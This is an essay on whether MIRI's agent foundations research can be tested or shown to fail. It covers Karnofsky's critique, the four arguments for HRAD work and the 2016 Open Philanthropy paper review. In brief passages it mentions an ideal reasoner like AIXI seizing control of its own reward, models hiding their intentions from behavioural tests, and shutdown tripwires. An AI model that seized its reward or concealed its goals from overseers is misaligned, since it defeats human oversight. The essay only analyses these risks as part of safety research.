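Yudkowsky wrote this before the reviews, so nobody can dismiss it as an excuse for bad ones. Soares also sent numerical predictions of the verdicts. But if Yudkowsky is right that useful ideas usually look obvious, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence against the research, and a difficult theorem is weak evidence for it. Useless ideas often look obvious too, so the likelihood ratio for "this seems trivial" may be close to 1.

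Yudkowsky's account suggests some better evidence. He expected much of the benefit to come from future graduate students who had learned to avoid known traps, so an observer could check whether AI researchers had stopped making certain mistakes and whether they had learned to avoid them from MIRI. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second is as hard as tracing a good student's success to bedtime reading.

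### Four arguments for the same research

MIRI later called this kind of progress deconfusion. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, defined it roughly as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of being confused at ten about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out after 1700. He admitted that for the moment people would have to recognise deconfusion about AI mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations.

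*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews what supporters and critics have written about HRAD research and distinguishes four arguments for it, one of which is deconfusion.

| Argument | What the research would provide | Is alignment hopeless without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for AI safety | No |
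| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any AI agent will behave | Yes |

Prediction is the easiest goal to refute because it covers every agent. If a theorist used a theory to forecast the behaviour of unfamiliar AI systems, a bad enough error would refute it. If one theory after another failed, people would have reason to give up the search. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, already considered the goal too ambitious, since no general method can work out the behaviour of every possible program. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction. John Wentworth did argue for it, but he wanted something closer to statistical mechanics, which makes useful predictions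 that nobody could calculate in practice from the laws of physics.

Precise specification needs a theory to work for only one system. It would fail if systems built from a finished theory were unsafe or too slow to be useful, or if advanced AI arrived before the theory was ready. Until one of these things happens, a critic can only argue that no such theory exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support the long chain of reasoning from an ideal agent to machine learning and then to advanced AI. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, called the belief he doubted "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Rice's wiki, describes this as the view that reasoning is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly, than like biological fitness. An unsuccessful search for a precise theory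 should gradually lower confidence that one exists, but it cannot refute the claim. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up "at some point", which sets no date by which he would be wrong.

The case for deconfusion combines two claims, that clearer concepts would help and that alignment is hopeless without them. The second would be refuted if somebody aligned a very capable system using only today's concepts, but nobody can observe that until such a system exists. Merely building a capable system without the theory would not refute it. Soares expected that to be possible, because evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. The first claim is easier to test. It would be wrong if researchers who had learned MIRI's concepts made as many mistakes about safety as those who had not, or if other research cleared up the same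 confusions sooner. Even Shah, who doubted the value of work further removed from actual systems, thought it important that people had become less confused about whether they could simply unplug a dangerous AI.

The argument from incidental utility is the weakest and the hardest to refute. It would fail only if the research taught nobody anything useful about safety, which a critic could probably never show, or if it did more harm than good, which a critic could try to show. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, has argued that the subject helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure could go wrong. He has also argued that such research might speed up the development of more capable AI, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on it.

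### How changing the argument can protect the research

The paper grew out of a blog post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (Rice, 2020), which expresses the case for making HRAD the top priority as a logical formula:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

If research on making machine-learning systems safe is unpromising, a supporter of theoretical research needs only one of three claims to be true: even an imprecise theory of rationality would help, researchers can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents, or they can find a precise theory of rationality and use it to align AI. A critic who accepts the same premise must refute all three claims, though refuting either part of the third is enough to refute it.

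A conclusion can reasonably rest on several independent arguments, but a supporter who gives one up should become less confident, unless that argument had contributed nothing. If the supporter switches to another argument after each objection and stays just as confident, the research has become unfalsifiable in practice, even though each argument could fail on its own.

Incidental utility does not appear in the formula because it supports a weaker conclusion. A hits-based donor who overlooks this difference can greatly overestimate the value of the research. Suppose HRAD research has a 50% chance of being mildly useful, worth 1 unit of good, and a separate 1% chance of being essential, worth 1,000. Its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.5 units. A donor who multiplies the 50% chance of incidental utility by the 1,000-unit payoff from deconfusion gets 500, which is nearly 50 times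 too high.

Rice and Manheim found that supporters had sometimes used more than one argument or left it unclear which they were making. That is not evidence that anyone was evading criticism. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, commenting on Rice's post, wrote that researchers there had different ideas about how the world was most likely to end up with aligned AI, and that it is hard to describe the way out of a confusion while still confused. Ngo, one of the critics, wrote that he had sometimes criticised claims that turned out not to matter much to the people doing the work, partly because nobody had set out their position clearly. Rice asked supporters which argument they relied on, and some answered. Bensinger rejected prediction as unrealistic in the time available and accepted something close to deconfusion and precise specification, while Wentworth chose prediction.

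### Turing, Shannon and Maxwell

Every argument except incidental utility assumes that people can work out the foundations of a subject before they need them. MIRI's main evidence was the history of basic science. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares wrote that humanity has a "reasonably good track record" of developing theory decades ahead of a technology. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed. Philosophers and mathematicians ran into paradoxes for hundreds of years when they reasoned about probability, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave it firm foundations. Three years later, Soares added the examples of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell, who reduced them to a few equations.

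These cases show that such theories are possible, can be extremely valuable, and don't require a working machine. Shannon described perfect chess without a computer able to play it. Theory has also influenced AI. Soares reported that the founders of Google DeepMind took the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, on how to solve reward-seeking problems in principle, as one of four signs that it was time to start working on general AI.

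Like Karnofsky's examples of hits, these are successes chosen after the fact. Soares didn't say how many theories led nowhere, so the cases can't show how likely a new attempt is to succeed. He also made his claim on the condition that people "put sufficient effort into it", so supporters of a failed theory can always say that the effort was insufficient.

The precedents also differ from agent foundations in that other people could judge the theories well before their practical value appeared. Turing answered a question that the mathematician David Hilbert had posed, so other mathematicians could recognise the answer long before anyone built a computer from it. Shannon's work could be checked against the rules of chess, and Maxwell's against Faraday's experiments. As Rice noted, the usual precedents are all precise theories, so they support precise specification better than they support a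 version of deconfusion that may never produce a precise theory.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application had preceded theory in many cases, but argued that certain theoretical insights had to come first where mistakes could kill people. This is a reason to want the theory early, though it does not make the theory easier to find.

### Altair's defence of research without experiments

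The essay *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of the method. Alex Altair, who had worked on agent foundations for a little over three years, described the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science. A mathematician can prove theorems that describe nothing in the world, whereas agent foundations researchers want to understand something real. But they work almost entirely by reading, thinking and proving theorems, and Altair found it hard to imagine how an experiment would help.

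Altair argued that researchers cannot yet experiment on the powerful agents that matter, because those agents do not exist and building one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. Altair also believed that people already have the information they need, since they know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work. They have yet to work out what follows from it, much as axioms already settle whether a mathematical conjecture is true before anyone proves it. The essay compares this to computer science, in which researchers designed programming languages before machines existed to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

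An anonymous commenter replied that people remember the elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Another commenter, aysja, defended Altair. aysja wrote that much of science began with reasoning from first principles, and cited Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". aysja added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a count of failures doesn't measure how valuable the successes were.

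This is the reasoning behind hits-based giving, and it has the same gap, because nobody knows the hit rate. Even experiments that lead nowhere help researchers discard bad ideas. Schrödinger's prediction became a success because biologists could examine the material.

Altair's replies were more moderate than the essay. Altair had not meant to rule out all contact with reality, worried constantly about whether the assumptions matched the world, and planned to look for concrete applications once a theory made strong claims. No theory did so yet, and Altair would not have been surprised if that took a few more years. In reply to a comparison with string theory, Altair said the aim was to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, gave an example. Wyeth had expected language models to be reasonably good, without special training, at a prediction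 task from the theory of ideal reasoning, and they apparently were. This shows that ideas from the field can lead to tests, but it is far from showing that those ideas make AI safer.

Altair had written that Turing developed his theory so that people could build better computers. Other commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve Hilbert's problem in pure mathematics and that his practical work came later. Altair accepted that the original claim was uncertain. Turing's theory still came before the technology, but it is a poor example of people preparing for a technology they expected.

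Mateusz Bagiński, whom the essay partly persuaded, considered it an open question whether a theory of agents would resemble the theory of computation or the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest.

### What MIRI recorded as failure

MIRI's researchers kept a record of disappointments. Each year they predicted how much progress they would make in each area, and later graded the result on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the figures for three years.

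| Research area | Predicted for 2015, 2016, 2017 | Graded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner | 3, 5, 2 | 5, 5, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Reasoning about more capable agents | 3, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Tolerance of human error | 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Specifying goals | 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

Research on tolerance of human error fell short two years in a row. MIRI also warned readers that its newer, broader categories made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. This openness suggests that MIRI was not trying to hide failure. But the researchers graded their own work and judged the importance of their results by their own standards. Even the lowest grade meant some progress, so no grade could show that a year's work had gone in the wrong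 direction.

The engineering-heavy projects that began in 2017 were a harder test. They also aimed at deconfusion, and Soares wrote in November 2018 that people who were not excited by MIRI's earlier theory would probably not be excited by them either, but that nobody involved expected the research to die soon. By the time of MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the projects had largely failed and the research leaders were turning much of their attention to finding something better. The researchers could recognise a failure and act on it, but their earlier confidence had rested on the same kind of intuition that guided the choice of problems in agent foundations, and outsiders could not check it because MIRI had kept the technical details private.

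## The sceptics' case that the work cannot be shown to fail

Long before MIRI began to keep research private, outsiders complained that they could not check its progress. The most thorough early critic was Karnofsky, who then co-ran GiveWell and later approved grants to MIRI.

### Karnofsky's advice not to donate

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, renamed MIRI in 2013, hoped to develop a theory of "Friendliness", its word for what people now call alignment, and perhaps to build a Friendly AI itself. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it and thought withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating.

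Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Singularity Institute had built an extremely powerful AI and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were safe, which 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail unless people can try something, see how it goes, adjust it and try again. He quoted Wei Dai, who had compared the problem to cryptography. After decades of practice, cryptographers were still finding that their security proofs were wrong or relied on a wrong definition of security, and the designers of a very powerful AI might not get a second attempt.

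Karnofsky next objected that the institute had ignored the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. He thought advanced AI could work the same way, and that people could then use it to test ideas safely before they built anything that acted by itself. He also thought the institute's picture of the future depended on too many specific assumptions. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless, and he compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

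Karnofsky also had a low opinion of the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, its only clear goals were basic ones such as a new website, and a thief had taken $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. He suggested that it test itself by inventing something useful enough to sell.

Karnofsky admitted that his objections did not amount to a tight case, because he considered the institute's arguments too vague for anyone to rebut. Each objection had several possible answers, and the institute had not said which it would defend. A similar problem had come up in a conversation the year before (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave abnormally. He granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess, because nobody knew how soon the systems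 that might need them would arrive. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

### The institute's replies and Karnofsky's change of mind

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's director a few months earlier, read a draft of the essay. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had never received a clear written answer, and he pointed to recent improvements, including a strategic plan and a list of research problems.

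Yudkowsky answered the objection about tools by arguing that "just make suggestions" is simple to say in English, but a programmer has to make it exact, and the exact version may have terrible results. In one reader's example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system accurately reports that the patient will soon die of it, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same expertise as building a safe agent. He also denied that most software merely gives advice, since a car applies stability control without the driver's permission. This was a good answer, and it looks better now that developers routinely turn language models into agents by letting them operate other software.

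Muehlhauser's answer to the charge of too many assumptions was less satisfactory. He said the institute did not depend on a single picture of the future, because its experts would also work out which research was likely to stay relevant as AI changed. Karnofsky responded that an organisation with a broader mission needed to be more impressive. Donors can hold a group with a narrow task to the particular results it promises. They have much less to check if a group promises to reduce the risk by whatever means turn out to work, although such a group is less likely to be wrong.

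Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk by September 2016, the same year as the first grant to MIRI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had wrongly taken experts' silence to mean that they knew of strong counterarguments and hadn't bothered to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most of their colleagues were not interested in AI risk. He expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the risk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Instead, Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky did not find the book's critics convincing. As far as he saw, none of the AI researchers among those critics used his distinction between tools and agents. In his longer account, Open Philanthropy's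 *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been "falsified".

Karnofsky had come to think that people could sometimes do a lot of good without feedback loops. Jeremy Bentham reasoned from simple principles to conclusions far ahead of his time, such as equal rights for women and an end to slavery. The corporate laboratories Bell Labs and Xerox PARC produced great value with very little competition or accountability. Karnofsky doubted that survivorship bias explained such successes, because so many of philanthropy's successes had come from a handful of the largest foundations.

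The laboratories are a poor parallel for agent foundations, however, because engineers at Bell Labs could tell whether a transistor worked, even if the lab answered to few outsiders.

Karnofsky still held the objection after he came to take AI risk more seriously. He considered feedback loops very powerful and thought that much of the effective altruism movement, including the people who had impressed him most, gave them too little weight. He also thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaws. His reasons for changing his mind included improvements in how MIRI was run, but no result from its research. The change is therefore evidence that MIRI was right about the importance of the problem, but hardly any evidence that its theory was helping to solve it.

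### Long arguments and the lack of correction

Feedback matters because small chances of error compound over a long argument. Suppose that the case for a piece of theory has 20 independent steps, from the definition of an ideal reasoner to the safety of a real machine, and that each step has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If experiments let researchers catch and correct four out of five mistakes, each step would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 20 are right would rise to about 82%.

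The anonymous commenter who replied to Altair's essay in 2025 made the same complaint without the numbers. The commenter wrote that people are very bad at long abstract reasoning unless they regularly check it against reality. Mathematics can make this worse by making claims about the world look rigorous when they rest on untested simplifications.

The best reply is that a proof is much more reliable than 95% per step, because other mathematicians and computers can check it. Researchers can also discover by mathematics alone that an approach is wrong. Soares gave an example in 2016. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, had identified two kinds of pattern that a good method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements should learn: which statements help to prove or disprove one another, and which resemble statements that have turned out to be provable. There was an obvious method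 for learning each kind, but either method made it impossible to learn the other kind. According to Soares, separating the two approaches was one of the key insights that led to logical induction.

This shows that agent foundations researchers can sometimes find out that they are wrong. They found that two attractive methods failed and replaced them with a better one, without using a working AI system. But the reply covers only the mathematical steps, not the steps that connect the mathematics to a machine. Dai's cryptographers sometimes had a valid proof but the wrong definition, and no proof checker can verify that a definition of safety captures what people care about.

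The objection also has less force against theory used to find flaws in a design than against theory used to show that a design is safe. One correct argument is enough to reveal a flaw, while showing safety requires every step to be correct. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that someone who read the equations of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, could see that such a system would try to seize control of its own reward. Hutter agreed after some discussion. Karnofsky's imaginary 100 experts were checking an argument for safety, where the objection is strongest.

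### The comparison with string theory

String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings. Most of its distinctive effects would appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator, so physicists have developed it for decades without a decisive test. String theory came up in the discussion of Altair's essay because of a worry that agent foundations researchers had also chosen a subject in which nothing could prove them wrong.

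The comparison is in one way too generous to agent foundations, because physicists cannot build the accelerator they would need, while anyone can run experiments on a language model cheaply. The anonymous commenter asked whether Altair's theories of agency applied to these models or to people and, if they applied to neither, why anyone should expect them to apply to the first dangerous AI. Soares himself had written that the first artificial minds would by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", without a clearly separate goal, which doesn't sound much like an ideal reasoner. The commenter thought that researchers would have to observe real systems to find out how far, if at all, they behave like agents.

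In 2026 one critic made the demand more specific. The critic recalled telling a university audience in Tokyo that agent foundations had not caught up with deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Researchers had worked since 2014 on mathematics that was supposed to apply to any agent, and capable language models had been available to apply it to since 2022. The critic wanted to know whether a language model revises its beliefs as logical induction would, and whether its internal calculations follow one of the decision theories that MIRI had studied. In the few attempts the critic had seen, researchers mostly asked models how they would act in a well-known puzzle. The critic would have been nearly as pleased to learn why the mathematics did not fit real systems as to learn that it did.

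Another critic, who had recently begun research in the field, compared some of its writing to the work of Jacques Lacan, a French psychoanalyst who expressed his ideas in a notation resembling algebra. The critic said that authors moved from metaphor to formula without stating their assumptions, and treated labelling a post speculative as permission to claim anything. Some readers objected that the critic wanted both more rigour and less formalism, but these demands are compatible, because a formula can be precise even when its author never properly defined what it describes. However, the critic gave only a few examples, and readers named several researchers who did not write like that, so the charge may be true of some authors but not of the field as a whole.

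Defenders have two general replies to the charge that the field escapes testing. One is that falsifiability is a standard for claims. Karl Popper proposed it for scientific theories, though Imre Lakatos later tried to judge whole research programmes. A plan to study logical uncertainty makes no prediction, so it cannot be false, just as a plan to explore a cave cannot be. This is a good answer to anyone who expects every early paper to predict something, but not to a donor, who needs to believe that the research will do more good than other uses of the money. That belief is a claim that can be wrong, and the donor can reasonably ask how far the researchers mean to pursue the work before they give up.

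The other reply is that experiments on present systems may be misleading about later ones. A weak system may behave well only because it would gain nothing by behaving badly, and AI systems may eventually invent new kinds of AI that have little in common with today's. Both possibilities are reasons to distrust reassuring experiments, but they don't excuse a theory that fails a test it ought to pass. If a theory is supposed to describe every agent, and a present-day agent meets its assumptions but contradicts it, the theory is wrong. If it describes only much more capable agents, its author should be able to say roughly how capable an agent must be for it to apply.

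Altair concedes most of this criticism by stating the aim of making testable predictions. The string theory comparison will no longer be persuasive if researchers in the field make such predictions and give up the theories that fail, but so far they have made few such predictions.

### Poor reviews that MIRI predicted

In late 2016 a donor in the effective altruism movement raised a different problem. Open Philanthropy had just published an assessment of MIRI in which reviewers found most of the papers they read unimpressive. MIRI had predicted this, saying that outsiders would need long conversations with its researchers to see the value of the work.

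The donor thought it more likely that the research was not very good than that Dewey had failed to understand it. The donor found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Paul Christiano, who was also involved, had worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent so much time on its arguments. If even he remained unconvinced, the donor argued, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". The donor had complained about MIRI's lack of tangible achievements four and a half years earlier and was disappointed to be repeating the complaint.

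Soares answered that he had predicted an 8% chance that one paper would impress the outside reviewers and a 20% chance that another would. He agreed that the proofs were easy, and said that one had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing the conflict between the two methods, which a reviewer judging the difficulty of a proof would miss. He also blamed himself for explaining the research badly. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings that he could have prevented by asking sooner.

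When a good review is this unlikely, a bad one is weak evidence. Suppose that a valuable paper has an 8% chance of impressing a reviewer and a worthless one has a 3% chance. An unimpressed reviewer gives a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.97, or about 0.95, which barely changes the donor's estimate. An impressed reviewer would have given a ratio of 0.08 / 0.03, or about 2.7. So the review was a real test, though one that MIRI was very likely to fail whether or not its work was valuable. MIRI could fairly say that failing it had changed little, but a donor who had started out doubtful still had no reason to give. Soares more or less agreed, writing that risk-averse donors were right to wait for clearer signs of success.

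Both sides named evidence that could count for or against MIRI, so the donor was wrong if the suggestion was that none could. The donor wanted good papers, respect from other researchers and interest from industry, and thought that logical induction might provide them if it became influential. Soares expected that better explanations would raise the opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff. The donor also bet Carl Shulman, another member of the movement, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The donor lost the following year, paid the money to MIRI at Shulman's request, and conceded that MIRI was doing better than the donor had supposed.

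Few critics risk being proved wrong so openly. But the bet was about the funder's opinion, and the other evidence the two sides agreed to rely on also consisted of people's opinions of the research. None of it would have shown directly whether MIRI was making AI safer. The objection still holds in this narrower form, and Soares's only answer was to ask for time.

### Whether experimental research is in a better position

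Most alignment researchers work on existing AI systems, training models to refuse dangerous requests, looking for signs of deception, or studying how models represent ideas internally. Their results are easy to observe, but they too hope their work will help with systems far more capable than any they can study. A defender of agent foundations argued in 2026 that almost all experimental safety research should therefore carry the warning "it is unknown whether this is actually relevant to AI safety".

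Each side suspects the other of choosing problems because they are convenient. The anonymous commenter of 2025 accused the theorists of looking under the street lamp, working where mathematics made things look clear. The defender later used the same image against experimenters, comparing them to people who map the pavement under the street lamps when they need a way to see through walls.

The defender is right about the final step because, as Altair argued, nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence. Another participant in the 2026 discussion added that no behavioural test could rule out that a model was hiding its intentions. When an experimenter concludes from good behaviour today that a much stronger system will also behave well, that conclusion is as untested as anything in agent foundations.

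But experimental researchers can find out much sooner that they are wrong. If a training method makes one generation of models more honest and fails on the next, everyone can see the failure. If it keeps working as models become more capable, that is some evidence, though never proof, that it will work on the next one. The critic who had invoked Lacan thought such evidence could matter a great deal under an international treaty that froze AI at a given level and let developers advance only when they were sure the next model was safe. Checking one model seemed easier to the critic than solving alignment for every possible model. An opponent replied that nobody knows how to prove even one model aligned.

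The value of experimental research for much stronger systems is also untested, so a donor who rejects agent foundations on that ground alone should reject both. The better argument for preferring experiments is that they give researchers more chances to discover mistakes along the way. This advantage could matter little if the most capable systems differ sharply from their predecessors, as some theorists expect. It would also shrink if agent foundations researchers began to state what their theories implied about each new generation of models before it appeared.

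## Whether expert reviewers can tell: the 2016 review of MIRI's papers

A donor who can't observe whether a theory makes AI safer can still ask experts. Open Philanthropy did this on an unusual scale in 2016, before its first grant to MIRI. It published many of the reviews, and MIRI published its predictions about them, so outsiders can examine both what the review concluded and how well it worked.

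### The papers, the reviewers and the questions

MIRI submitted five recent results, all of them on highly reliable agent design:

- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a program that checks a proof that its next version is sound before installing it. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logic of any real power cannot prove its own consistency, so the program cannot simply trust every proof that an equally powerful successor would accept. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software, for a logic called HOL, that supports any fixed number of such steps by giving each version slightly stronger assumptions than the next.
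- "Uniform Coherence", later renamed "Inductive Coherence", defines probabilities that respect the logical relations between mathematical statements. Someone who has not computed a very distant digit of π might give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, and the ten probabilities should add up to 1.
- "Asymptotic Convergence" gives a way of learning to predict the results of computations from patterns in earlier results, even when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.
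- An unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy also deals with estimating the results of computations that are too expensive to complete.
- The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, rather than simply MIRI's five best results, because it wanted to know what another new researcher would add. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. Soares had thought of "Uniform Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as a single result because MIRI was interested in the conflict between their methods, but the reviewers judged them separately. His own list also included a paper on how idealised reasoners can learn to predict one another. He gave it a more than 40% chance of a good verdict from outside reviewers, higher than for any paper they actually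 read. The selection probably made MIRI look somewhat worse than a free choice would have.

Open Philanthropy asked its four technical advisers and eight external reviewers to assess MIRI's research. The advisers were the AI researchers Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Seven of the external reviewers were professors of computer science and the other was a graduate student. Each of the four written papers had two advisers and two external reviewers, except Fallenstein and Kumar's, for which Open Philanthropy struggled to find even one external reviewer with the right background. (These figures add up to seven external reviews, though there were eight external reviewers.) MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential for the time being, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying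 MIRI's research programme and talking to its staff. Finally, the advisers and the staff responsible for the grant met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy asked the two groups different questions. It asked the external reviewers whether a paper was sound, new and clear, how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and how much the paper added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. It deliberately did not ask them about AI risk. It asked the advisers whether the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI had in mind was real, how much the paper helped overcome it, and how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safety.

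This division was sensible, because a professor can judge a theorem without having a view about superintelligence. But as a result, only the advisers and Dewey gave an opinion on what a donor most needed to know.

### Agreement about quality, disagreement about relevance

Both groups found most of the work competent but not impressive. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception, and opinions on Kosoy's draft varied widely. With the advisers' help, Open Philanthropy compared the papers' combined value to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and it expected a student with a supervisor to do considerably better.

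Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers. Fallenstein and Kumar's external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer considered the result an important milestone and the paper exceptionally well written, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to judge the paper's technical quality, though one thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of.

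"Uniform Coherence" impressed neither of its external reviewers. One thought the theorems seemed correct but saw no reason for a real decision-maker to care about the properties the paper defined. The algorithm was also far too slow to use, and anyone who stopped it early could not tell how good its estimate was. The other reviewer called the paper's importance largely subjective and wanted natural examples in which the method did better than earlier methods.

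"Asymptotic Convergence" did worst. One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem, though they suspected the authors could repair it. This reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in another month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two". MIRI had needed a week or less, which lies between these estimates, so the reviewers seem to have judged the difficulty reasonably well.

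They had more trouble with relevance. One adviser rated Fallenstein and Kumar's paper about as promising as other proposed research on AI safety, and the other rated it less promising than usual. Both doubted that future AI systems would run into the problem it addressed. The more favourable adviser thought the paper's assumptions about AI were somewhat less plausible than those behind other safety research, but that if they held, the case for its usefulness was significantly stronger.

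The less favourable adviser said the work might matter if AI developers built systems that reasoned by proving theorems, and would probably be irrelevant if they built systems that relied mainly on heuristics, or rules of thumb. Developers have since built systems much closer to the second kind. But Soares had already rejected this test. He argued that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will probably work badly too, so AI designers would still need to know which kinds of reasoning about oneself are reliable. He accepted that there were good reasons to think the problem could wait, but he did not propose another observable test in his reply.

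Soares traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning advanced AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. A reviewer could not test either belief by checking MIRI's proofs.

The advisers were less divided over the other two papers, at least in the reviews that Open Philanthropy had permission to publish. The adviser who reviewed "Uniform Coherence" rated it average at best, but thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result. They added that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper, and might be fruitful. Soares considered this the achievement, so at least one reviewer had noticed it, apparently by reading a MIRI blog post.

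The adviser who reviewed "Asymptotic Convergence" changed part of their review after talking to the others. The discussion gave them a better reason to care about the topic, because they now saw how such research might help an AI system estimate its own uncertainty when it lacks the computing power to use its model of the world fully. They still did not think the paper made much progress.

Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers and was generally the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that this might be because he understood the alignment problem better. He might also have spent more time on these subjects because he already found them promising. With only four advisers, nobody could tell the two explanations apart.

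### What Soares predicted

Before the papers went out, Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's investigation of the grant, asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. He also invited MIRI to say so if the exercise seemed a waste of time. Soares replied with probabilities, which he warned were rough.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uniform Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Probably correct, but unexciting |
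| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Easy results with gaps in the proof |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

The percentages are for external reviewers. Soares was right about "Uniform Coherence" and close on "Asymptotic Convergence". He predicted the complaint that "Asymptotic Convergence" ignored standard simplifications from online learning, and explained that most of them would change the problem into a different one from the one MIRI was studying. One external reviewer did ask why the paper had not used the simplest standard algorithm. Soares answered that it contained an example designed to show that this algorithm fails.

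He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anybody called the result incorrect. The same reviewer said the gaps made it impossible to tell whether the theorem was valid. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. The reviewer missed the point of one example but found real faults elsewhere.

The clearest miss was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Soares had expected most reviewers not to understand it, and a few to dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible. One success at 10% does not show that his probabilities were bad. If the seven external reviews had been independent, his figures would have implied a probability of

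1 − 0.9 × 0.8² × 0.92² × 0.75² ≈ 0.73

that at least one reviewer would be impressed by something. He should have expected some praise, but not for that paper.

The miss is more informative about the reviewers. They praised one paper for careful work on a hard problem that specialists in proof-checking software already recognised, and were unimpressed by proofs that Soares agreed were easy. Their judgments evidently reflected some kind of quality, since they would have had little reason to single out one paper if they had disliked everything MIRI did or been unable to follow it.

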